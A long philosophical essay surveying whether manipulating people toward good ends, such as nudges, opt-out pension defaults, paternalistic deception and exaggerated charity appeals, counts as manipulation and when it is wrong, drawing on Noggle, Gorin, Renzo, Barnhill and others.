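# Manipulating people toward genuinely valuable ends

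## What it means to manipulate someone toward something good

Manipulation, in the everyday moral sense, is influence on another person's choices that is neither honest persuasion nor coercion. Guilt trips, flattery and peer pressure are familiar examples, and calling something manipulation is usually a criticism. Philosophers disagree about how to define it more precisely. Until fairly recently, they discussed manipulation mainly in passing, especially in medical ethics, where many hold that a patient's consent is invalid if her doctor manipulated her into agreeing. Robert Noggle surveys the work on manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; revised March 2026).

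A benevolent manipulator means to bring about something good, either for the target (the person whose choice he is trying to influence) or for other people, and he may gain nothing himself. For example, he might trick a friend into seeing a doctor, who finds a tumour in time. The usual complaint against manipulators is that they do harm or use people for their own gain, as when Iago wrecks Othello's life or a salesman talks a widow into a loan she cannot repay. That complaint does not seem to apply to benevolent manipulation, which raises the question of whether the good result makes the manipulation less wrong, or even not wrong at all.

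There are two simple views of why manipulation is wrong, and both face objections. One is that manipulation is wrong only because it harms the target, so harmless manipulation is not wrong. Noggle finds few if any defenders of this view, and he gives a reason to doubt it: people who argue about whether governments may steer citizens toward better choices do not consider the question settled once someone shows that the citizens benefit. The other view is that manipulation is wrong whatever it achieves. But an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is seems to act rightly, and a rule that condemns him is about as hard to accept as Kant's rule against ever lying.

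In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper on the programme of Bowling Green State University's 2012 workshop *Manipulation*, Kate Manne considers paternalistic manipulation, which aims at the target's own good. Since the manipulator is neither hurting the target nor taking advantage of her, Manne suggests, whatever still seems wrong with his behaviour may show what is wrong with manipulation as such.

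### Manipulation and its neighbours

Noggle imagines that Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving has tried giving her reasons, without success, and is unwilling to use force. Noggle lists ten tactics still open to him, including charming Tonya into wanting to please him, exaggerating the advantages of the choice he prefers, nagging, threatening to sulk, warning her that her friends will scorn her, heightening a fear she already has, and making her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his (gaslighting).

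Honest persuasion differs from all of these because Irving would offer Tonya reasons he himself thinks are good and let her weigh them. Coercion differs by applying more pressure. On one account that Noggle reports, it attaches incentives to a choice that are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them.

A lot of influence is neither argument nor force, and much of it is innocent. People cheer up their friends, calm each other down and light candles for their spouses. As Manne points out, these acts are not quite rational persuasion, but they need not be manipulative either. So manipulation cannot be defined as all influence other than argument and force. Theorists have tried to define it as influence that bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion, but each definition has problems.

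Anne Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* compares two similar cases. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money, but he spends a weekend telling her repeatedly that she will make her parents sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that what she did was wrong, and she returns the money out of guilt. The father uses repetition to make her feel guilty in both cases, but Barnhill counts only the first as manipulation because there he produces more guilt than he himself thinks the situation warrants.

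Nudges raise a related difficulty on a larger scale. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used this name for changes in how options are presented that predictably alter what people choose, without removing any option or making one significantly harder or more expensive to choose. For example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthy food at eye level, or a surgeon who favours an operation tells her patient that 90 per cent of people survive it. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when told this than when told that 10 per cent die. Some nudges only inform people and are hard to object to, but those that work through quirks of attention or reasoning are controversial.

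Defenders of nudging often reply that some arrangement is unavoidable, since a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Noggle responds with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Jones uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The example defeats inevitability as a complete defence of nudging, but it does not settle whether nudges are objectionable. Jones ruins his rival's chances, while the cafeteria manager is trying to do the students some good, and whether that difference matters is still in dispute.

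"Manipulation" also has a technical meaning in debates about free will, where it refers to a neurosurgeon, a cult or a supernatural being rewriting all or most of a person's mental states. Most people think that such a victim lacks free will, and some philosophers argue that everyone would be in the same position if every event were determined by earlier causes. Ordinary manipulation changes a person far less. When Tonya is nagged or flattered, she still makes a choice, and her mind is largely the same as before. Few philosophers have explored whether she is slightly less free as a result.

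### Five cases

"Manipulating people toward something good" covers more varied situations than the phrase suggests. Five examples show the range.

In *Backsliding*, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner, but now she is tempted to go back. Irving uses one of his manipulative tactics to keep her to her decision, perhaps persuading her that her friends would drop her if she returned.

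A teacher manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up careers she could not otherwise have entered and makes her better at examining her own beliefs and choices.

In the French film *Amélie*, a shy young woman sets out to improve other people's lives in secret. Among other schemes, she engineers a love affair between two people who never asked her to.

An employer enrolls every employee in a pension plan by default. Employees can easily opt out, but few do, so more of them save for retirement.

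A fundraiser makes a woman feel guiltier about distant poverty than he thinks she has reason to feel. She then gives money to a charity that uses it extremely well.

The first two come from Noggle, who uses them to ask whether manipulation always works against a person's control over her own life. The third is Manne's main example, and she finds Amélie "creepy rather than cute". She grants that nothing Amélie does is sinister and that most of it turns out well, at least on the surface. Still, she thinks the people involved would have a fair complaint if they learned of the scheme.

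The opt-out default is a doubtful example of manipulation. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, holds that calling opt-out rules manipulation stretches the word until it is useless. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, classes automatic enrolment with warnings and reminders as an intervention that preserves freedom. Yet Dworkin attributes the default's effect to people's tendency to stay with whatever is already in place, even when they could easily switch to something better. Relying on that tendency is at least close to playing on a weakness. This borderline case is useful because, if it is innocent, one can ask what it lacks that the other cases have.

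The fundraiser's appeal for a donation is manipulative only because it exaggerates. Barnhill quotes an earlier article in which Noggle imagines someone vividly describing the plight of starving children in Rwanda so that the listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper moral weight. Noggle denies that this is manipulation, even though it appeals to feelings, because it moves the listener toward the response that the speaker thinks is right. The fundraiser, by exaggerating, knowingly pushes the listener beyond that response.

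### What makes an end good

Defending any of these people requires some idea of what it means to do someone good. Philosophers use the term "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than good as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three families. Hedonists say that only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Desire theorists say that well-being consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theories say that some things make a life better whether or not the person wants them, and these are what "objective goods" means here. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* gives pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy as examples; many people also include health. On such a view, a recluse who doesn't want friends may still be worse off for having none.

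If some things are objectively good for people, a benevolent manipulator can say that he gave his target something valuable even if she never wanted it. That alone does not make the manipulation permissible. Even if friendship would be good for a recluse, it doesn't follow that his neighbour may trick him into it. And if autonomy is itself an objective good, a manipulator who secures someone's health may also harm her by undermining her autonomy.

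People who excuse a manipulator because the end was good may have different things in mind. Barnhill has a case in which a patient refuses his heart medicine until a nurse says, flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" He smiles and takes it. One could defend the nurse by her motive, which was to keep him alive, and that defence would hold even if the pharmacy had sent the wrong pills and they made him ill. One could defend her by the result, even if she only wanted to finish her round early. Or one could say that the patient wants to live and merely hates swallowing pills, so she was helping him to an end he already had. This last defence fails if he has thought it over and would rather take his chances without the medicine, however kind she is and however well he does on it.

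Backsliding is the clearest case of the third kind of justification, because Tonya had decided to leave before Irving did anything. The default is a weaker case. Supporters of nudging say they steer people only toward what those people themselves consider good, and most employees presumably do want an income in old age, but the employer has not asked each of them. The student may not have considered the careers that the course opened to her. The matchmaker has a good motive and, at first sight, a good result, but she cannot claim to be carrying out anyone's plans but her own.

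Dworkin similarly distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with a person's choice of means, for instance by making motorists wear seatbelts when they prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist overrides the ends themselves, for instance by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even though he cares more about the wind in his hair than about safety.

On Dworkin's analysis, a person acts paternalistically when he interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be for her good. Manipulation can count as interference without closing off any option, if distorting how someone decides is enough to interfere with her autonomy. *Internal and External Paternalism* removes this doubt by defining paternalism to include interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on her liberty.

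The donation case is not paternalistic on either definition, because the money helps strangers and leaves the donor poorer. Dworkin makes the same point about pictures of starving infants that prompt people to contribute to Oxfam. The influence may be benevolent, but it is not for the sake of the person who receives it. The case could count as what Dworkin calls moral paternalism if the fundraiser aimed to make the donor a better person, even if her life went no better as a result, but fundraisers do not normally have that aim. Unlike Tonya, the donor can complain that somebody used her for the benefit of others. So part of the ordinary complaint against manipulators applies here, even though the fundraiser keeps nothing for himself.

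### Whether it is manipulation, and whether it is wrong

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence, just as murder is defined as wrongful killing, would merge the two. The philosopher Allen Wood objects that moral argument should start from facts about the situation that give us reasons to condemn or approve, and that a word that already implies a verdict doesn't help us find those facts. If manipulation is wrong by definition, anyone who thinks Irving did right by Tonya has to deny that he manipulated her, and the dispute becomes one about vocabulary.

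There is some evidence that people conflate whether an influence is manipulative with whether its goal is good. Dworkin reports experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum (2015) in which people judged whether a nudge was manipulative partly by whether it favored their own politics. In almost every case, respondents on the left supported nudges when the example served a liberal cause and opposed them when it served a conservative one, and respondents on the right did the reverse. If liking the goal makes an influence look less manipulative, people may accept a method without examining it because they approve of the goal.

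The second question requires distinguishing *pro tanto* from *prima facie* wrongs. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if it is wrong in one respect, which always counts against it but can be outweighed. An act is *prima facie* wrong if there is a presumption against it that fails in some circumstances, leaving nothing wrong to outweigh. Misdirection in sport is a likely example of the second kind, since a footballer who feints has nothing to apologise for. If Irving's manipulation of Tonya is *pro tanto* wrong but justified by the danger she is in, he should still have looked first for an honest way to help her. If the presumption against manipulation fails in her case, the fact that he would be manipulating her gave him no reason to look for one.

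## Manipulation as influence that bypasses or misdirects reason

Someone could defend Irving by denying that he manipulated Tonya. Whether that defence works depends on what manipulation is, and many philosophers start by contrasting it with honest persuasion. A persuader works through the other person's reasoning, so perhaps a manipulator bypasses it or works against it. This idea has strict and loose versions, and on some of them a good enough end can mean that an influence isn't manipulation.

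Comparing three of the earlier cases requires a little more detail. In *Backsliding*, suppose Irving keeps Tonya away from her abusive partner by convincing her that her friends would drop her if she went back, though he has no real grounds for thinking so. The teacher gets the student into her class by telling him he has a rare gift for the subject, though she doesn't believe it. The employer announces the pension default in a letter that most employees throw away.

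### Influence that skips deliberation

Taken literally, "bypassing reason" means producing behaviour without any input from the target's deliberation. The standard example is a subliminal message. If flashing the words "Drink Coke" on a screen made people buy one without weighing anything, nearly everyone would call that manipulation. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey, Noggle adds hypnosis and behavioural conditioning, but warns that people wildly exaggerate how well all these techniques work.

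Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes a more extreme example from Alfred Mele, who writes on free will. A dean wants Beth, an academic in one of his departments, to work harder. He hires psychologists who brainwash her into being a highly productive scholar and erase any values that were holding her back. The dean could say that he has given Beth something worth having, since significant achievement is on Hooker's list of objective goods, but that is no reason to doubt that he manipulated her.

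Eric Cave extends the idea to unconscious motives. He distinguishes a person's "concerns", the things she consciously favours, from motives she is unaware of, and defines motive manipulation as getting her to act by engaging those unconscious motives. In his example, a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play. Halfway to the theatre he triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the opening.

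Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation bypasses deliberation, and he is right not to. As Noggle points out, none of Irving's ten tactics bypasses Tonya's deliberation entirely. When she worries about losing her friends, she is weighing a consideration, even if it is a bogus one. The student also thinks about his supposed gift before he signs up. Of the three cases, the pension default comes closest to bypassing deliberation, since an employee who never opens the letter saves without thinking about it. A definition of manipulation as bypassing deliberation would therefore exclude the two people who deceived somebody, but might include the employer who wrote to everyone.

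### Influence the target does not notice

A less demanding idea is that manipulation gets past the target's conscious reasoning because she doesn't notice it. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation lacks knowledge or understanding of how someone is influencing her. In an especially influential version from 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat manipulation as hidden influence, influence that people aren't aware of and, in the words Noggle quotes, "couldn't easily become aware of".

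One of Gorin's cases suits this view well. Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and she wants an expensive treatment for one of her lesser ailments. Her doctor thinks she has at most six months to live and that the treatment should go to someone who would benefit from it for longer. He does not intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90 per cent do, and she decides it is too risky. He has said nothing false about the odds, and she knows which figure he gave her, but she doesn't know that she decided as she did because of his wording.

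The hidden-influence view also helps explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy. On many theories, autonomous people reflect critically on what moves them, and people can't reflect on an influence they haven't noticed. This applies even when the manipulator has good intentions, since a well-meant influence can be just as hard to notice as a selfish one.

But a lot of manipulation happens in plain view. It is hard to miss someone nagging you or trying to make you feel guilty. Some philosophers therefore say that a manipulator has to hide only his intentions. According to Radim Belohrad, a manipulator's real intentions always differ from the ones he projects, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator's methods obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Noggle's counterexample is a teenager who nags her parents for a new phone. They know exactly what she is after,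 and she has no need to be able to deny it.

Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, an early working draft, describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of getting drunk, and he makes no secret of his motive. After a particularly stressful event she gives in, her work suffers and he gets the job. It is hard to deny that he manipulated her, even though she knew all along what he was trying to do.

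The hidden-influence view counts Irving and the teacher as manipulators, because Tonya and the student don't know that they are being lied to. But if Irving stopped lying and instead nagged Tonya every evening until she promised to stay away, he would not count as manipulating her on this view, which seems wrong. Whether the default counts as manipulation may depend on how the view is worded. Employees could easily find out about the default by reading the letter, so it seems not to be manipulative by the test that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum propose. It may be manipulative under Ware's stricter wording, because few employees understand that their own inertia keeps them in the plan.

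### Influence that gives no reason

The loosest version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including nagging, guilt trips and the doctor's choice of wording. Joseph Raz's remark that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" can be read this way.

This account also counts too many other kinds of influence as manipulation. J. S. Blumenthal-Barby mentions graphic pictures of the effects of smoking or texting while driving. A smoker may learn nothing new from such pictures, yet they don't seem obviously manipulative. Noggle adds appeals to the Golden Rule. Asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do may affect their feelings more than their beliefs. He also mentions dressing up for a job interview, which gives the panel almost no evidence of what the candidate is like from day to day. Even if one calls all of this manipulation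 in a neutral sense and accepts that some manipulation is fine, one still has to explain what makes the rest objectionable.

Anti-smoking pictures seem innocent because the fear they arouse fits the facts, not because they serve a good end. The end could have been the explanation, since people in the experiments that Dworkin reports found nudges less manipulative when they liked the politics behind them. But suppose health officials find that more smokers quit when the pictures show an injury that smoking hardly ever causes. That campaign looks manipulative, even though its end is as good as the ordinary campaign's. Equally gruesome pictures that scare parents away from a vaccine, by showing a reaction that affects one child in a million, also look manipulative. That case is weaker evidence, because the end has changed and the fear is also out of proportion to the danger.

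One could broaden the idea of reasoning to include well-founded fear. The warnings would then no longer count as manipulative, but as Noggle observes, we would still have to ask which appeals to emotion are manipulative. The idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer more or less that question.

### Framing that nobody can avoid

Some defenders of nudging argue that because some framing is unavoidable, deliberately choosing the more helpful framing isn't manipulative. A surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate still has to say one first, and an employer needs a default for employees who never return a form.

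The story of Jones, who used the crush in a subway car to shove his rival off the train, counts against this argument as it stands. Noggle notes that Massimo Renzo argues in a similar way.

Unlike Jones, who meant to harm his rival, the surgeon means to help her patient. But suppose Jones had instead shoved a stranger off the train to stop her from signing a ruinous loan. He might have a good excuse, but he would still have shoved her. If framing is like shoving, the surgeon's good intentions affect whether she may manipulate her patient, not whether she is manipulating him.

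A better version of the defence is that a surgeon who frames the odds deliberately may leave her patient's reasoning no worse off than a careless surgeon would. If she chose her wording by tossing a coin, he would be just as exposed to its effect and would reason no better. Jones's case is different, because his rival would have stayed on the train if Jones had kept his elbows in.

That seems right as far as it goes, but she could give both figures and make sure the patient sees that they amount to the same thing. The employer could ask new employees to choose for themselves whether to join the plan. Some framing is unavoidable, but people can often avoid relying on it to produce a particular decision.

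### When the manipulator needs the target to think

Gorin argues that manipulation need not bypass or damage reasoning. His main example is a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. The candidate quotes Scripture in his speeches, though he doubts that God exists and that Scripture is true. Some of his listeners conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He seems to have manipulated them, but he did not bypass their reasoning. His plan depended on it, because they had to treat his quotations as evidence of his character and draw the conclusion he wanted.

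The obvious reply is that the candidate engaged the voters' reasoning only to subvert it, since they might well have voted differently had they known what he believed. Gorin tries several meanings of "subvert" and finds a counterexample to each. Suppose it means interfering with someone's thinking, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. Then Ms Jackson's doctor did not subvert her reasoning, because he only took advantage of an existing quirk.

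Perhaps subverting someone's reasoning means preventing it from serving her own aims. That covers Ms Jackson, who wanted every chance of better health. But Gorin also imagines a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision that her own considered judgment supports. Her doctor frames the information so that she makes the decision her reasoning would have led her to if she had been well. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her, but that the manipulation isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, partly because she isn't responding to reasons well enough and partly because, from her own point of view, she has good reason to make this choice. He expects some readers to object that this isn't manipulation. They may be right, since anyone who thinks manipulation must damage reasoning will naturally say that the doctor was repairing hers.

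Gorin claims that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. He imagines planning to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. Until then, he gives her sensible advice and sound arguments to win her trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. If she later reads about the plot in his journal, he says, she can reasonably judge that he was manipulating her throughout. His other example is a candidate who cares only about global warming. She polls the voters, adopts the policies they like, argues for them persuasively and wins. We can even suppose that the popular policies were the right ones. Once in office, she starts cutting emissions, which most of her voters oppose.

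That candidate is a benevolent manipulator, but the example is less clear than Gorin needs. She misled the voters about how much her environmental policies mattered to her, so they may have lacked a strong reason to vote against her. The unfinished plot is more convincing because the victim still has a complaint, even though all the advice was good and she was right to take it. A sceptic could answer that the plotter was only preparing to manipulate her and never did.

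### Falling short of one's reasons

Several recent accounts still define manipulation by its relation to reason but don't require the manipulator to bypass it. For example, Jason Hanna proposed in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". On this definition, the anti-smoking pictures are not manipulative if they help a smoker take seriously a danger he already knew about, and the doctor does not manipulate the depressed patient. More generally, non-rational influence that improves the target's deliberation does not count as manipulation, so the definition excludes some benevolent influence.

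How many cases of benevolent manipulation this account covers depends on what "worse" means. If it refers to how well the target reasons, Irving manipulated Tonya, because he gave her a groundless worry. If it refers to whether she reaches the right conclusion, he improved her deliberation, and hardly any successful benevolent manipulation would count as manipulation. The first reading is more plausible, since a lie doesn't stop being manipulative because it turns out well.

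The teacher's flattery spoiled the student's thinking about whether to take the class, but the class made him better at examining his choices for years afterwards. She manipulated him if Hanna means the student's deliberation about this one decision, but perhaps not if Hanna means the student's deliberation in general.

In 2018, Gorin defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. His working draft already contains the idea and illustrates it. An honest persuader who notices a hole in her own argument will usually stop, even if her listener hasn't spotted it and is going along, because she wants him to be convinced for good reasons. Most manipulators care only about whether the influence works.

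Benevolent manipulators fall in between. A doctor who frames the odds to steer her patient toward a helpful operation would stop if she learned that the operation wouldn't help. So the patient's reasons guide her decision about what he should do. But she chose the framing only because it works, and it might have worked just as well for a useless operation. On this view, a good end connects the manipulation more closely to the target's reasons, but it remains manipulation.

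The pension default looks much the same. Even if the employer would withdraw a bad plan, the employees' inertia would have kept them in it as reliably as it keeps them in a good one. Gorin's draft describes two cafeteria managers, one who arranges the food so that customers choose healthy dishes and another who puts the most profitable dishes at the front of the line. He thinks it plausible that both manipulate their customers, but concedes that he has no general account of what makes a process track reasons. Without one, it is hard to know how many everyday influences, possibly including a doctor's friendly manner, would fail the test.

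Renzo's 2025 definition deals most directly with benevolent manipulation. According to Noggle, Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, in order to make her fall short. She might fall short by failing to do what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason.

Tonya has excellent reasons to stay away from her partner, but she stays away because of an invented threat to her friendships. The student takes a class that is good for him, but he takes it because he believes he has a gift that his teacher doesn't think he has. On Renzo's definition, Irving and the teacher are both manipulators, however well things turn out. Like Gorin, Renzo thinks that manipulators make use of people's reasoning. Irving's lie works only because Tonya can see that losing her friends would be a reason to stay away.

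The default is less clearly manipulation on this definition. An employee who has never thought about pensions isn't trying to respond to his reasons, so the employer has nothing to interfere with. And he stays in the plan for no reason, rather than for a wrong one. If this is correct, Renzo can agree with Dworkin that an ordinary opt-out rule is not manipulation and still condemn an employer who hides the opt-out form from people trying to decide.

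The word "intentionally" may make Renzo's definition too narrow. Irving does intend Tonya to act on the false worry, since that is how his plan works, even though he tried giving her honest reasons first and would presumably be happier if she stayed away because she saw the danger. But a friend who blurts out anything that might stop her, without caring whether it is true or fair, may have no such intention. Marcia Baron argues that such recklessness, combined with the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, can be enough for manipulation.

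### Which reasons count

Noggle's main reservation about these definitions is that "reasons" can mean too many things. It can refer to moral or prudential reasons, for example, and to the reasons a person accepts or the reasons she really has. The second distinction matters most for benevolent manipulation.

In a case from Gorin, Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, and Jacques kills himself. Whether James led Jacques astray depends on which reasons count. He did not lead Jacques away from the reasons Jacques accepts, but he probably led him far from the reasons Jacques really has.

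Suppose a neighbour lures the recluse who doesn't want friends to a dinner party by pretending to need help with a broken tap. Judged by the reasons the recluse accepts, the trick draws him away from what he has reason to do. But if friendship is an objective good, he has a reason to go whether he knows it or not, and the trick brings him closer to acting as he should. So if we judge by people's real reasons, a manipulator who is right about what is good for them can claim that she helped them respond to those reasons. Renzo's point about wrong reasons applies here, because the recluse went to the party to help with a tap and not because of the value of friendship.

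If accepted reasons are what count, it matters whether the target already shared the manipulator's end. Tonya had decided to leave before Irving did anything, so she seems clearly to have shared his. But the reasons she accepted then may differ from the ones she accepts tonight, when she misses her partner and wants to go back. Whether Irving is holding her to her own judgment or overriding it depends on which set we use. Either way, he has misled her about her friends, so her reasoning is faulty even if she ends up where she wanted to be.

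Judging whether influence bypasses or misdirects someone's reasoning also requires a standard to compare that reasoning with. Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy*, complain that many philosophical accounts overlook how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. An ideally rational employee would compare pension plans and choose one, and by that standard everyone who stays in the default plan through inertia is reasoning badly. But if the employer had set no default, many of the same people would have put off the decision for years, so it is hard to say what good reasoning the default disrupted.

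## Manipulation as trickery or pressure

The trickery account looks for a fault in the particular belief or feeling that the manipulator gave someone, rather than in how well she responded to her reasons overall. A lie gives her a false belief. Perhaps other manipulation resembles lying, except that the fault may be in a feeling, a desire or a pattern of attention. Noggle (1996) set out an especially influential version of this account in *Manipulative Actions*.

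### Standards for beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle compares the manipulator to someone adjusting levers in the target's mind. Each lever has a proper setting. Beliefs ought to be true, and a person ought to attend to whatever bears on her decision. Her strongest desire ought to be for what she believes she has most reason to do, so tempting her can move a lever without teaching her anything false. Emotions ought to fit the facts in kind and strength, and make the important things stand out. To act manipulatively is to try to move a lever away from its proper setting, or further away if it is already off.

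For example, Paul wants Peter to dislike their friend Mary. When Mary has to cancel a picnic, Paul tries to make Peter angry, though the occasion calls only for disappointment. In another case, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks so that she will give his wish for Chinese food more weight than she should. She already knew what he wanted, so he has not deceived her about that.

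On this account, the method of influence matters less than its direction. A psychologist practises therapy if he uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient thinks he has reason to do. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling".

The fundraiser does more than that. Suppose he thinks that guilt of roughly 4 out of 10 would fit the woman's situation, because she could easily have given something years ago and never did. She now feels 1. If he describes what hunger does to a child until she feels 4, he is counselling her, however upsetting the description. He goes wrong when he then asks what her coat cost and dwells on it until she feels 9 and writes a cheque.

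The fault is the extra 5 points of guilt. Nothing is wrong with the cheque or with her belief that the charity does excellent work. He manipulated her whether she would have given the money at 4 points of guilt, which would make the extra guilt unnecessary, or only at 9, which would make the gift depend on the fault. If she had done nothing wrong, any guilt would have been too much, though pity might have been fitting.

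If he stops at 6, she ends 2 points above the right amount, having begun 3 points below it, so she is closer to it than when they met. Noggle specifies in a footnote that a manipulator tries to make people fall further short than they already do. Taken literally, this means the fundraiser did not manipulate her, even though he knowingly went too far. One could answer that the first part of his appeal helped her up to 4 and the rest led her astray. This answer works if he could have stopped at 4. But if his only film leaves people feeling either 1 or 6, showing it may bring her as near to the right feeling as he can get her, and it is much less clear that he manipulates her.

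Noggle's explanation of why manipulation is wrong doesn't depend on its outcome. He thinks people have certain aims simply as rational and moral agents, such as believing what is true, acting on their own conclusions and having emotions that fit the situation. Someone who deliberately tries to frustrate those aims treats the target as less than a person. So the fundraiser degrades the donor even if her money saves lives. Noggle treats this as a *pro tanto* wrong.

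Noggle also mentions manipulators who put someone into a bad state as a step toward a good one. The teacher who flatters her student into taking a valuable class is one of them. He thinks whether she may do this depends partly on how important the final state is, if there is no other way to reach it, and partly on how bad the intermediate state is.

### Bad reasons offered as good ones

Claudia Mills proposed a similar account in 1995, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. She holds that a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. He cares whether a reason will influence the target, not whether it supports the conclusion.

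Unlike most manipulators, benevolent ones generally have a good reason they could offer. Irving could tell Tonya that her partner is likely to hurt her again. The fundraiser could explain what the charity achieves with each donation. Either may have tried the good reason, found that it didn't work, and substituted a worse one for the same choice. On Mills's account both manipulate, because only the reason they offered matters, even if a better one existed.

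But some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Barnhill's example is a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers keener. The nurse who flirts with her patient isn't giving him an argument for heart medicine either. Noggle makes the same criticism of Mills, and he thinks such tactics frustrate people partly because the manipulator has stopped giving reasons. His own account covers these cases because a desire or an emotion can be faulty even when nobody has argued for it.

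### Whose standard counts

The fundraiser manipulated the donor because he thought she should feel no more than 4. Suppose a colleague uses the same words but sincerely believes that anyone who buys an expensive coat while children starve ought to feel 9. Noggle's test is whether the influencer is trying to lead the target away from what he himself thinks is right for her, so the colleague does not manipulate anyone.

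Noggle has two arguments for using the influencer's standard. One is that it keeps manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false and has lied even if it turns out to be true. The other is that people can't obey a rule against manipulation unless they can tell when they are breaking it, and the only standard an influencer can be sure of knowing is his own. Noggle accepts that, by this standard, a racist who stirs up fears he shares is not manipulating his listeners, and neither is a child who sulks because she truly believes everyone should be attending to her. He criticizes them on other grounds, and he thinks a sincere racist may well be worse than one who is only pretending.

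Many people will find this too lenient. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, quotes Jason Hanna's example of a cult leader who sincerely believes that his recruiting tactics help people see the truth. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines Egon, who thinks that other people's minds are in ideal condition when they serve him. On Noggle's account, Egon can deceive and frighten people without manipulating them, because he never leads them away from what he considers ideal. Werner points out that we normally expect self-centred people to be more manipulative, but on this account, the more distorted their idea of what is good for others, the less they manipulate.

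Werner also describes the opposite case, in which a racist school principal thinks that one of his students should remain ignorant and afraid, but out of professional habit treats her with respect and teaches her something. By his own standard he has led her astray, so it seems that he manipulated her by being decent. Noggle could reply that a man acting from habit isn't trying to lead anyone anywhere, but the case of Egon is harder to explain away.

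Dunstan keeps the influencer's standard but argues that some techniques are manipulative whatever their user believes. Some cults practise "love bombing", showering newcomers with exaggerated affection. The recruiters may sincerely think joining is good for people, but they know they are pretending to care more than they do. This is a good reply, but it works only because the recruiters are deceiving people by their own standard. It doesn't apply to a preacher who sincerely expects the world to end next year and terrifies her congregation by telling them so. Dunstan discusses a television preacher who sells survival equipment between sermons, and he treats her profits as evidence that she is insincere, but there would be no such evidence against a preacher who had given away her own savings.

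Like Marcia Baron, Dunstan thinks recklessness can be enough for manipulation. A busy waiter tells a customer that the vegetable soup is vegan without knowing or caring whether it is. He hasn't exactly lied, but Dunstan counts him as a manipulator because he made no effort to avoid misleading her. Michael Klenk similarly defines manipulation in terms of carelessness about whether one's influence reveals reasons to the target. This would count many zealots as manipulators, since someone sure of his cause may never ask whether the fear he is spreading is justified.

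Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which the honest preacher does manipulate her congregation if her methods in fact damage their thinking. But well-intentioned people who are simply wrong may then count as manipulators. Suppose a doctor uses frightening pictures to put a patient off an operation, relying on the best research of the day, and the research later proves mistaken, so the fear was misplaced. Werner finds it odd that someone could manipulate another person by moving her toward what they both, after serious reflection, consider ideal. Hanna can soften this objection by allowing that a manipulator may be blameless. And since his proposed definition covers only non-rational influence, if the doctor had instead set out the research in a table, she would have been mistaken but not manipulative.

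Noggle has a different worry, that there may be no objective fact about which emotion is appropriate. This worry is serious in the donation case because people disagree deeply about what the well-off owe to the poor. Until they settle that, nobody can say whether the sincere colleague induced too much guilt or the right amount.

The target's own standard is no better. Noggle rejects it because influencers often don't know what the target considers ideal. Werner adds that it doesn't cover people who exploit an existing weakness. If the fundraiser met a woman who already thought she deserved to feel terrible about everything, he could raise her guilt to 10 without departing from her standard.

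Under the influencer's standard, being convinced that you know what is good is less of a defense than these examples suggest. Irving is certain that Tonya should stay away from her partner, and the teacher is certain that the class is worth taking, but neither believes the story they told. To avoid the charge of manipulation, they would have to think the worry or the flattery was justified, not just useful.

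But people can easily confuse what is useful with what is justified. A fundraiser who has spent twenty years trying to feed children may come to feel that whatever emotion brings in money must be the right one. On the influencer's standard, he then stops being a manipulator, while on the objective standard his change of mind affects only how much to blame him.

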